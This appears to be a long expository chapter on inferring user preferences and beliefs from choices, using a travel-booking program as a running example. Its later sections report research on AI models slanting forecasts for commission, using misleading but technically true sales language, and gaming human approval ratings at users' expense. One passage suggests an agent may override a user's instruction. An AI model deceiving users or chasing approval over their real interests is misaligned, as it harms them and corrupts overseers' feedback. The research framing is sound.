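Köszegi and Rabin propose finding, for each state, a time when the person understands what outcomes are worth to them in that state. For hunger, this is probably when they are hungry, and for fullness, when they are full. Ordinary choices made at those times reveal how the person ranks the options within each state. To compare states, an observer also needs something whose value does not depend on the state, such as retirement savings, which Köszegi and Rabin suggest. The observer finds out how much of their savings the person would give up for improvements in each state and compares the amounts.

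Suppose a meal service can give someone either an appetiser on a day when she is hungry or a main course on a day when she is not. Her true valuations, in dollars of retirement savings, are as follows.

| | When hungry | When not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Appetiser | $5 | $1 |
| Main course | $12 | $3 |

The appetiser on the hungry day is better for her, because it is worth $5 and the main course on the other day only $3. But suppose she has α = 3/4. If the service asks while she is hungry, the main course on the other day seems worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 12 = $9.75, so she picks it. If the service asks while she is not hungry, the appetiser on the hungry day seems worth only 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = $2, so she picks the main course again. If the service asked both times, the matching answers would make it more confident in a mistake. The method avoids this by having the service ask about the appetiser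 only when she is hungry and about the main course only when she is not.

The comparison depends on savings being worth the same to her on both days, which might not be true of cash. In the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, which Schilbach describes, hungry men bought old books, knick-knacks and second-hand clothes that they could barely afford, and often couldn't understand afterwards why they had. If hunger changes how freely someone spends, the dollar amounts she states when hungry and when full are not comparable. Measuring savings by a distant use, such as a pension, is probably safer, though few people consider such uses when choosing a meal.

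On the mornings of ordinary meetings, a travel program could ask the traveller how much punctuality is worth to them, because their mood then is closest to the mood they will be in when they arrive. If the answer is $800, the program can use that value for bookings made weeks ahead or just after an embarrassment. If it also learns that punctuality feels worth $2,000 right after a late arrival, and that the traveller then acts as if it will be worth $1,400 on a later trip, it can calculate α as (1,400 − 800)/(2,000 − 800) = 0.5. It could then correct for that mood when interpreting other choices made in it.

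Sometimes people cannot be asked what they want once they are in the situation the choice concerns. A living will, for example, gives instructions for a time when the person may be too ill to decide. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which 10 per cent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42 per cent of cancer patients. These were different people, so the figures do not show how many healthy respondents would change their minds, but they are still a reason to be careful about applying a healthy person's instructions to their later illness.

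### When weak self-control looks the same

The state-by-state method also depends on knowing when a person understands their own preferences. Köszegi and Rabin accept that for impulsive consumption this may be when the impulse is absent. In one of their examples, the inferred preference depends entirely on which state is chosen. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now, but she asks for them during labour.

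Suppose a woman plans a natural birth but asks for an anaesthetic during labour. One explanation is projection bias. She could not appreciate how bad the pain would be until she felt it, so her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her, and her doctor should give her the anaesthetic. The other explanation is weak self-control. She understood the pain but could not carry out her intention when relief was available, so her earlier choice is the better guide, and her doctor should help her keep to her plan. DellaVigna's survey of field evidence, *Psychology and Economics*, likewise treats self-control problems as unusual preferences but projection bias as a kind of mistaken belief.

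Her later feelings do not settle the question. According to Schilbach, the economist Thomas Schelling described women who asked for anaesthesia during labour and regretted it afterwards, including women who had given birth before. The regret fits weak self-control, but a woman who is no longer in pain may also underrate how bad it was. Having given birth before does not rule out a misprediction either, since the office workers had been hungry thousands of times and still mispredicted their tastes.

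Better evidence comes from varying a person's state and the delay before the outcome separately. Projection bias implies that the present state affects choices about the future even when the delay is the same. Impatience implies that delay affects choices even when the state is the same. Schilbach reports an experiment that varied both, with 13 people recovering from heroin addiction who took a substitute called buprenorphine. They said how much they would pay for an extra dose, either just after their regular dose or two hours before it was due. The median answers were:

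| | Extra dose later today | Extra dose next week |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the regular dose | $50 | $35 |
| Two hours before it | $75 | $60 |

Participants valued next week's dose $25 more when they were deprived, even though that deprivation would have passed by then. Projection bias would explain this, but impatience alone would not. Deprived or not, they valued a dose $15 less if they had to wait a week for it, which could be ordinary discounting or a particular weakness for immediate relief. The sample is too small for the exact amounts to mean much, but the same design can be used to look for both causes. In the childbirth case, one could ask women about a future birth while they were in pain for some other reason. If pain made them more likely to choose anaesthesia for a birth months away, that would support projection bias.

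Changes in people's finances can also distinguish projection bias from lack of self-control. People who save less than they planned may lack self-control, or they may have failed to foresee that they would get used to spending more as they grew richer. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that projection bias predicts that people who are growing poorer will save more than they planned. Lack of self-control would still lead them to save too little.

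An agent could face this problem whenever a user reverses an earlier instruction. Suppose the traveller asks a week ahead for the early train, then asks for a later one when the alarm goes off. They may not have realised how tired they would be, or they may lack the self-control to get up. If they also avoid early trains when they book a week ahead on a tired evening, projection bias is probably part of the cause. If tiredness doesn't affect their advance bookings but they keep changing them on the morning of the trip, weak self-control is more likely. The agent would need to see several such choices before it had good reason to override either instruction.

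Köszegi and Rabin also suggest having people bet on their own later choice by attaching a small payment to one of the options. A person who attaches it to an apple and then eats sweets has probably mispredicted her choice. But the bet does not show whether she would be better off without the sweets. It can also fail as a test of belief, because someone who foresees temptation might use the payment to encourage herself to choose the apple.

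Kőszegi and Rabin argue that measures of happiness can help where choices cannot. They cite a study in which people who were statistically likely to smoke were happier, on average, where tobacco taxes were higher. This is evidence that higher taxes were good for them, whether they had underestimated addiction or lacked the self-control to stop. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that anyone can yet measure happiness with confidence, but they think the measures only need to improve on the untested assumptions that economists already make.

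### Preferences not yet formed

Instead of mispredicting a definite taste, a user may have no preference about some feature of a plan because they have never had to think about it. A traveller who does not know what a flexible ticket allows cannot say how much flexibility is worth to them. If they pick the cheaper, inflexible plan, an observer may wrongly infer that they do not value being able to change trains.

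*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help users form preferences as well as ask about them. In its model, CoPref, a simulated user begins with preferences about only a few features. The remaining features fall into three groups, taken from research on consumer information. For *search* features such as price, a question is enough, because the user already knows what they want. For *experience* features, the user has to see examples before they know what they want. For *credence* features such as technical fabrics, the user needs an explanation of how the options differ. After each message from the agent, the user gains a preference about any feature that the message addressed in the way its group requires.

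Saracay and colleagues tested the model with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, but they differed in which features they needed help with. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. These results show that the help enabled people to answer, but not that they would have been happy with a sweater chosen on the basis of their answers.

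The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by then, and the agent and shopper succeed if the pick is the target.

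Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time on average when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when a question was enough for every feature, and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent in any of the three domains, though newer models may do better. The agents failed partly because they hardly ever explained technical features unprompted, although they asked many questions and showed examples. Even when the target was among the five recommendations, the shopper sometimes did not know enough to recognise it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

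An important limitation of CoPref as a model of how preferences form is that each shopper has a target from the start, so the agent is helping them discover a fixed answer. A real user's preferences might depend on which examples the agent showed first, and then there would be no fixed target to score the result against. The target is also a past purchase or rating, which may reflect a passing mood. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two further simplifications: one suitable message is always enough to form a preference, and the user never revises it.

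For some preferences, neither an example nor an explanation can replace trying the option. If a user's mistakes disappear once they have tried each plan, an observer can give more weight to the choices they make afterwards. A traveller who has taken both A and B several times knows what each journey is like, so their next choice is better evidence of their preferences than their first.

But the snack experiment shows that familiarity does not always remove mistakes, and a single trial can create new ones. Schilbach describes a related error called attribution bias, in which people's judgment of something depends too much on the state they were in when they last experienced it. For example, visitors are less likely to recommend a zoo if it rained while they were there. A traveller who had a bad cold the first time they took plan B may avoid it for years, even if they don't dislike buses. Before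 treating such a choice as a settled preference, a program should try to find out what the earlier trip was like, or wait until the traveller has tried B on a better day.

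## Estimating preferences from the choices

If the program has kept a copy of each display, and the traveller can judge how much punctuality will matter to them on the day, the program can estimate v, the dollar value the traveller puts on arriving on time, from the plans they picked. It also has to allow for travellers who only partly believe the display and for occasional careless picks.

### The procedure

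The first step is to write utility as a function of outcomes rather than plans. As before, arriving on time is worth v, arriving late is worth nothing, and the program subtracts the price. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that estimates can fit more and more choices without approaching the true utility. It also shows that this need not happen when the choices are about money and more money is always better, so measuring utility in money helps.

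Next, the program inserts the user's expectation. A simple assumption is that the traveller mixes the shown forecast with what they believed before:

q = w × f + (1 − w) × b

Here f is the displayed chance of arriving on time, b is the traveller's estimate of that chance before seeing the display, and q is their estimate when choosing. The trust weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the forecast, to 1, for someone who accepts it completely. The traveller's expected utility from a plan is then q × v minus the price.

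The third step turns expected utilities into the probability of each pick. People do not always choose the plan that looks best to them, so the program uses the logit choice rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

EU is expected utility, exp is the exponential function, and β measures how sensitive the traveller is to differences between plans. If β is 0, they pick at random, and as β grows, they pick the plan that looks better more reliably. With β = 0.05 per dollar, they pick a plan that looks $20 better about 73 per cent of the time, and one that looks $60 better about 95 per cent of the time. With more than two plans, the probability that they pick a given plan is its exp(β × EU) divided by the sum of exp(β × EU) over all the plans.

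Finally, the program updates its beliefs about the traveller by Bayes' rule:

P(v, w | pick) ∝ P(pick | v, w) × P(v, w)

The last term is the probability the program gave to a pair of values for v and w before the choice. The program multiplies it by the probability of that choice under those values, does the same for every other pair, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This calculation does not use the true chances of arriving on time. An analyst who used them in the second step would overestimate v, as in the earlier examples.

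### When distrust looks like indifference

The program usually knows neither v nor w. Suppose that before seeing the display, the traveller thought both plans had a 0.90 chance of arriving on time. After seeing it, they believe 0.90 + 0.05w for A and 0.90 − 0.10w for B, so A's believed advantage is 0.15w. Since A costs $60 more, it looks better when 0.15wv is above 60, or

wv > 400

The traveller's choices depend only on the product of trust and value. A traveller who values punctuality at $800 but gives the forecast a weight of 0.4 will tend to pick B, exactly as often as a fully trusting traveller who values it at $320. If the program assumes that everyone fully trusts its forecasts, it will infer a value of $320 and mistake the first traveller's distrust for a weaker preference for punctuality. It might then not buy a $50 upgrade that actually raises the chance of arriving on time by 0.10,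 although the upgrade is worth $80 to that traveller.

To see how much one choice can reveal, suppose v is either $300 or $800, w is either 0.5 or 1, the four combinations are equally likely at first, and β is 0.05 per dollar.

| v | w | Chance of picking A | Probability after A | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| $300 | 1 | 0.321 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| $800 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
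| $800 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

If the traveller picks A, the probability that v is $800 rises from 0.50 to 0.76. If they pick B, it falls to 0.26, and nearly all of that 0.26 comes from the possibility that they value punctuality but only half believe the forecast. A program that fixed w at 1 would calculate a probability of 0.07 after B. If the traveller did value punctuality but was sceptical of the forecast, the program would have almost ruled out the correct value of v after one choice.

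The result also depends on β. If the traveller were much less careful, with β = 0.01, picking A would raise the probability of $800 to only 0.57.

More choices between the same kinds of plans would narrow down the product wv but wouldn't separate w from v. The question about certain outcomes, described earlier, can separate them. Suppose the program asks whether the traveller would pay $500 more to be certain of arriving on time rather than late. With v = 800, they accept almost every time, and with v = 300 they almost never do, so the answer identifies v but not w. If the traveller has picked A and then accepts, the probability that w is 1 is still only 0.66.

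When the program asks this question, it should ask the traveller to take both outcomes as given. If it presents punctuality as something it guarantees, the traveller may discount the guarantee like any other forecast. With w = 0.5, paying the extra $500 would then seem to bring only half of the $800, so a traveller who cares a great deal about punctuality would refuse, and the program would conclude that v is $300.

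Once the program has determined that v is $800, it can estimate w from choices on ordinary menus. The traveller will pay up to $120 extra for A if they fully believe the display, and up to $60 if they half believe it. When A costs $90 more, they pick it with probability 0.82 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

Another way to separate v and w is to ask what the traveller believes before they see the display. Suppose they already thought A was 0.05 more likely to arrive on time. With v = 800 and w = 0.5, they will pay up to $80 extra when the display shows an advantage of 0.15, and up to $40 when it shows 0.05. Dividing the $40 difference by 0.10 gives wv = 400. If the display showed no advantage, they would still pay up to $20 extra because of their earlier belief, so (1 − w)v = 20/0.05 = 400. Adding the two equations gives v = 800. This works only when the traveller's earlier belief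 is known and favours one plan. If they thought the plans equally punctual, as in the table, they would pay nothing extra at a shown advantage of zero, whatever the values of v and w, so (1 − w)v could not be estimated this way.

### Inferring preferences and false beliefs together

Computer scientists call inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning. Early methods usually assumed that a person acts nearly optimally apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, also allowed for systematic errors. They described a person by their utilities, their beliefs about the world, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisy their choices are. Their program listed many combinations of these, used the logit rule to calculate how likely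 the observed actions were under each one, and updated the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.

In one example, someone walks through a small town, passes a noodle shop that is closed, and eats at a vegetarian cafe. They may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If they were confident that it was open, the route is most likely when they like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the route is equally likely however much they like noodles. So an observer can't estimate the person's taste for noodles without also considering what the person believed about the shop. The person may also have taken the long way round to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, in which case the route would reflect that temptation rather than a taste for noodles.

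Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgement. When they asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the program scored highest. In another test, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts on two days and go to the vegetarian cafe on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, treating the doughnuts as lapses, and 54 per cent of the human judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is very weak evidence that most people would agree. People's guesses may also be wrong, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard.

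*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring a person's goal and changing beliefs from all their actions. The method gives each combination of goal and starting situation a weight, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each action as it occurs. This extends the calculation in the table to many steps. Because the number of possible beliefs becomes hard to manage over long sequences of actions, the method assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly. This assumption excludes the false beliefs that a program offering forecasts would most need to allow for.

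In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watched a person do tasks with known goals. They treated consistent mistakes as evidence of what the person wrongly believed about the effects of their actions. They then held those beliefs fixed while inferring the person's goals in new tasks.

To estimate the beliefs, they searched for rules of cause and effect under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. Several sets of rules often fitted equally well. With only one task, for example, a computer could explain every action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets ruled out this explanation. Assuming that the person expected only physically possible movements also helped.

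In a simulated grid, a standard method that assumed people's beliefs were correct failed to learn the goals of people with false beliefs, while the two-stage method learned those goals accurately. Estimating goals and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Bayes' rule can account for uncertainty about both, but it can't provide information that the choices lack. Here, that information came from the tasks with known goals.

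The researchers also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program worked out where each player was trying to go and took the action that would actually get them there. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that real people's mistakes can follow a pattern a computer can learn. It is weaker evidence about inferring preferences, because the players' goal was obvious and only the simulations tested whether the method could recover unknown goals. Reddy and colleagues also assumed that the players' beliefs stayed the same, and modeled those beliefs with at most seven adjustable numbers.

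A travel program could use the two stages. Suppose the traveller also sends parcels to a client who charges exactly $1,000 for a late delivery, so the value of punctuality for parcels is known. The display gives one courier a 0.15 higher probability of being on time, and the traveller, who had thought the couriers equally reliable, will pay up to $75 extra for it. They must therefore believe the advantage is 75/1,000 = 0.075, so w is 0.5. If they will also pay up to $60 extra for plan A on their own trip, and trust the train forecasts as much as the courier forecasts, v is 60/0.075 = $800. The last assumption is the weakest, since someone may have had much worse luck with trains than with parcels.

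### Asking about simulated behaviour

If a user sees what happens in a simulation, an observer doesn't have to guess what the user expected. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built the ReQueST system on this idea in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. ReQueST first learns a world model from records of random exploration. It then generates short episodes of behaviour and asks the user to label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains several neural networks on the labels to predict the user's judgements, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied. An agent then plans actions that the networks predict the user will rate highly.

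The system selects four kinds of episodes for the user to label. The first are episodes on which the networks disagree, because a label there is likely to be informative. The second are those the networks rate highest, because a user who objects to one has found a mistake that the agent would otherwise exploit. For example, a travel program that had never learned that the traveller dislikes early starts might propose an otherwise excellent plan that leaves at four in the morning. The third are those the networks rate lowest, to check that they recognise danger. The fourth are those unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

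Unrealistic episodes can be very informative, but a user may not understand them, so ReQueST has a setting that trades informativeness against realism. Unrealistic episodes were essential in a navigation task, but in a car-racing game the system did best when limited to episodes that were possible under its world model. The question about certain lateness involves a similar compromise, because no railway sells a ticket that guarantees a late arrival, but the traveller can easily imagine one.

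In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained by older methods, which could collect feedback only on behaviour that had actually occurred, failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had designed the task so that the older methods would rarely encounter the danger during training. In a fairer comparison, ReQueST still needed fewer labels than a method that also used the world model but picked its episodes at random.

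The users in these experiments were all computer programs that labelled episodes by a fixed, correct standard, so the results don't show how real people would react to invented episodes or whether their labels would be consistent. The users also judged the episodes they saw and never chose between plans, so the method is a good way to learn v but can't reveal how much a traveller trusts a forecast.

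### Recent work on imperfect choosers

A person's choices depend on how they decide, as well as on their preferences and beliefs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with five features of how the chooser decides: sensitivity to differences in value, discounting of the future, a tendency to look only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and lapses in which the choice is random. The choosers were three AI language models playing games about sharing money and protecting a common resource. The researchers told the models which preferences to adopt, such as caring about the environment or only about their own earnings.

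A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to others, or it may not have looked far enough ahead to predict the benefit. Abels and colleagues kept every combination of preferences and decision-making features that fitted the choices, then averaged over the features, so that uncertainty about the features carried over into the estimated preferences. Adding the two rows for each value of v in the table of v and w does the same on a small scale.

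They also had to fix the scale of utility, because doubling every utility has the same effect on the choices as doubling the sensitivity. In the travel example, counting a dollar of fare as one unit of utility fixes the scale, so β can be estimated from the traveller's response to price.

The researchers predicted choices they had held back better when they allowed for these imperfections than when they assumed that the models planned perfectly. Estimates from one game also helped somewhat to predict behaviour in the others. The researchers gave the models 15 separate tests, ten established and five new, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. The preferences inferred from these tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. A program that relies on a single hypothetical question about punctuality might therefore predict a traveller's choices poorly.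 Unlike travellers, though, language models can face the same situation ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which makes their random variation easy to measure.

The method also does not test whether the chooser believes what it has been told. The instructions stated how the other player would behave, and the analysis assumed that the model expected this behaviour, which is equivalent to setting w to 1. If a model misunderstood or doubted the stated behaviour, this assumption would have distorted the other estimates.

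Allowing for lapses is worthwhile even for the simple travel program. If the traveller answers at random one time in ten, accepting the $500 offer after picking A raises the probability that v is $800 to about 0.98. If the program didn't allow for lapses, it would treat the answer as practically certain, and one accidental choice could leave its estimate of v wrong for many trips.

### Comparing an agent's plans

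Few studies have asked people to choose between plans that an AI agent might carry out. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants compared 1,130 pairs of plans for repairing harm that an agent had already caused, for example by posting confidential information in a public channel. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight attributes, such as speed, thoroughness and likelihood of success, and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out.

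The participants read a description of the situation, the state of the computer and the text of the two plans, but they did not see predicted outcomes and had to imagine the results themselves. Their ratings for likelihood of success roughly show what they expected, although a 4 out of 5 is not a probability and may mean different things to different people.

The researchers used a logit model to estimate how the ratings affected the choices. An extra point for speed multiplied the odds of picking a plan by about 1.29, an extra point for focus by about 1.28, and an extra point for thoroughness by about 0.73. So with the other ratings held equal, people tended to avoid the more thorough plan. Likelihood of success had almost no effect.

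People who choose simple plans may still want thorough repairs. Suppose a complete repair is worth 10 units to someone and a partial one 5, and they think the thorough plan has a 0.4 chance of working and the simple one 0.9. The thorough plan is then worth 4 to them and the simple one 4.5, so they pick the simple one. Including a separate term for likelihood of success does not fully correct for this, because the logit model adds the two ratings, whereas expected utility multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. The eight ratings probably overlap too, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

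Two people rated the same pair in 130 cases, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues interpret this as a real difference in values. It could equally be a difference in expectations, since two people who want the same outcome will pick different plans if they disagree about which one will work. Showing both people the same forecasts and asking whether they believed them would help distinguish these explanations.

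The choices were still useful. The researchers trained a small language model on them and used it to pick the best of ten plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thirty other people then watched videos of agents attempting 50 tasks. The researchers estimated that these judges would prefer the agent with the trained model to the same agent without a planning step 67 per cent of the time. But an agent that used written criteria to choose among ten plans did almost as well, and the difference between those two was within the margin of error. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing several plans, rather than from what the model had learned about people's preferences. The judges had not chosen between the written plans themselves, so the study does not show how often people would change their minds after seeing the results.

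### Assuming the wrong menu

The logit rule compares the chosen plan with the other plans on the menu, so the program also needs the set of plans the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping caught their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf, but the shopper never noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

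Something similar could happen on a travel site if plan C, which costs $130 and has a shown 0.94 chance of arriving on time, appears below the bottom of the screen. The traveller sees only A and B and picks A, so an observer who knows this can infer that v is above $400. If the program assumes that the traveller also considered C, it will infer that they paid $50 extra to improve the chance by 0.01, and that v must be above $5,000.

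Freedman and colleagues tested different mistakes of this kind with simulated people crossing grids with lava. The mistakes did little harm on average if the best route was on both the person's real menu and the one the robot assumed. They prove that the gains and losses cancel exactly when the person would pick the same route from either menu and each menu is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. The worst results came when the person's menu lacked the best route and each menu contained routes that the other lacked. The average loss was then about nine times as large as when the robot's menu only contained extra routes, although a few extreme cases accounted for much of this. In such cases the person's pick can be the worst route on the robot's menu, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants.

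Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a larger menu, which makes the worst case less likely. This advice doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot already assumed too large a menu. Under the logit rule, the odds of picking A rather than B do not depend on what else is available, so a program that can't tell whether the traveller saw plan C can leave C out and learn only from the comparison between A and B. It then learns nothing from the traveller's possible rejection of C, and the method fails if C is so similar to A that it mainly attracts people who would otherwise have picked A.

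It is better to record which plans appeared on the screen and which the traveller opened. A surprising estimate can also be a sign that the program is wrong about which plans the traveller saw. If a traveller's earlier choices all imply a v of about $800 and the next implies more than $5,000, then before changing its estimate, the program should ask whether the traveller saw plan C.

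## When the system can slant the forecasts

Suppose the company behind a travel program earns a $15 commission on plan A and nothing on plan B. If the program displays the true chances of arriving on time, 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, plan B looks $20 better to a traveller who values punctuality at $800. Under the logit rule, with the earlier sensitivity of 0.05 per dollar, this traveller picks A about 27 per cent of the time. If the program displays 0.95 and 0.80 instead, A looks $60 better and the traveller picks it about 95 per cent of the time. The average commission rises from about $4 to about $14 a trip, and travellers who switch from B to A lose an average of $20 each.

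This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a program on users' approval also rewards flattering forecasts. The program can have an incentive to slant its forecasts even if it earns the same reward for any booking. Suppose the traveller could instead join the meeting by phone, which is worth $570 to them. With honest forecasts, the best plan looks worth $560, so the traveller stays at home. With the slanted forecasts, A looks worth $580, so they book it. The incentive disappears if the traveller has to take one of the plans and every plan earns the same reward.

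If the traveller believed the slanted display and the program kept a copy of it, an analyst can still infer that v, the value of punctuality, is above $400. A company could therefore know quite well what its users want while regularly steering them towards something else.

Slanted wording is harder to allow for. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how AI models described sponsored books and other books to shoppers. Models with a persuasive objective used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for the sponsored books, and added caveats and warnings 55 points more often for the others. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Without the persuasive objective, descriptions of the two groups hardly differed.

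*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a customer who wants a laptop with five features and is offered one with only two of them. The sales assistant never directly lies, but it answers a question about a touchscreen by praising "a responsive panel", and the customer comes to believe the laptop has all five. Similarly, a travel program could display the true 0.90 and 0.85 but call plan A "wonderfully dependable". If the traveller then expects 0.95 and 0.80, an analyst using the recorded numbers will wrongly put v above $1,200.

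Designers cannot rule out this problem by training only on simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to make simulated customers buy a product also became better at making real people buy it.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Many AI models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they favour more common. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this can reward misleading advice, because people usually rate advice before they find out how it turns out. Their ratings then depend on what the advice led them to expect.

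Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value what a user does after a conversation. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they now believe. The hindsight value is the utility that a world model predicts from the same action. For the traveller, with an accurate world model, these are:

| Display | Traveller's pick | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
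| 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B | B | $560 | $560 |
| 0.95 for A, 0.80 for B | A | $580 | $540 |

Training on foresight would favour the slanted display by $20, and on hindsight the honest one by $20. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore simulates what happens after the user acts and shows an evaluator the result before asking for a rating. A rating given after seeing a real or simulated outcome is called a hindsight rating.

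Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer couldn't see the features and had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, and picked which of two stores' chatbots had given better service. In the ordinary version, it compared the chatbots right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. For each task, they used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

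They scored the true utility of each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a suitable television for $1,860 when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

After training with immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, its average rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. In both cases, the model kept producing new answers for scoring during training. Training on immediate ratings with a fixed set of comparisons reduced true utility less, to −0.51, perhaps because the model had less opportunity to learn what pleases the evaluator. But in one conversation, a chatbot trained that way still recommended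 a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product data did not give its resolution.

The effects extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a test of recognising invented answers, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after ordinary training on shopping conversations, but was 0.58 after hindsight training.

The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings. The participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

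| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that users' approval of advice can be a very poor measure of whether it helped them.

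The study is weaker evidence about forecasts. The chatbots were small models released in 2023 and 2024, and participants shopped for features that the researchers had assigned to them. The hindsight was one fact that anyone could look up in the product data, whereas a travel program would have to predict uncertain results. The published version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the findings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but no independent group seems to have replicated the study yet.

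The simulated evaluator is another source of doubt. In ten scenarios, the language model always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people. But a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that language models had only a limited ability to predict how students would rate feedback on high-school biology answers, though information about the individual student helped. Judging whether a television has 8K resolution depends less on personal taste than judging whether feedback was useful, so a simulated traveller might be less reliable than a simulated shopper.

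### Simulating with the system's own world model

Liang and colleagues claim that simulated outcomes help even when they come from the AI's own world model. In one test, they simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, instead of the larger Llama-3.1-70B. True utility after hindsight training dropped from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

Liang and colleagues' argument requires that the chatbot's conversation with the user not affect the result the world model predicts for a given action, though it may affect which action the user takes. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, because a model that reads that the train is "almost never late" might simulate a punctual train.

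Independence does not make the simulation accurate. Suppose the world model always gives A a 0.95 chance of arriving on time and B a 0.80 chance. It then values A at $580 and B at $520, whatever the program told the traveller, so training will reward the program for getting the traveller to take A. If the part of the program that writes the display has the true figures, it can increase its reward by overstating A's chances. Independence stops the program from improving the rating of a given choice by slanting the display, but the program can still gain by steering users towards plans that the world model overrates.

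Using the same simulator for both the display and the hindsight rating would hide its errors. If the simulator gives A a 0.95 chance of arriving on time, about 95 of 100 simulated trips will do so, and the forecast will look accurate. Hindsight simulation can reveal exaggeration that the program added after running the simulator, but only real results can reveal exaggeration in the simulator itself.

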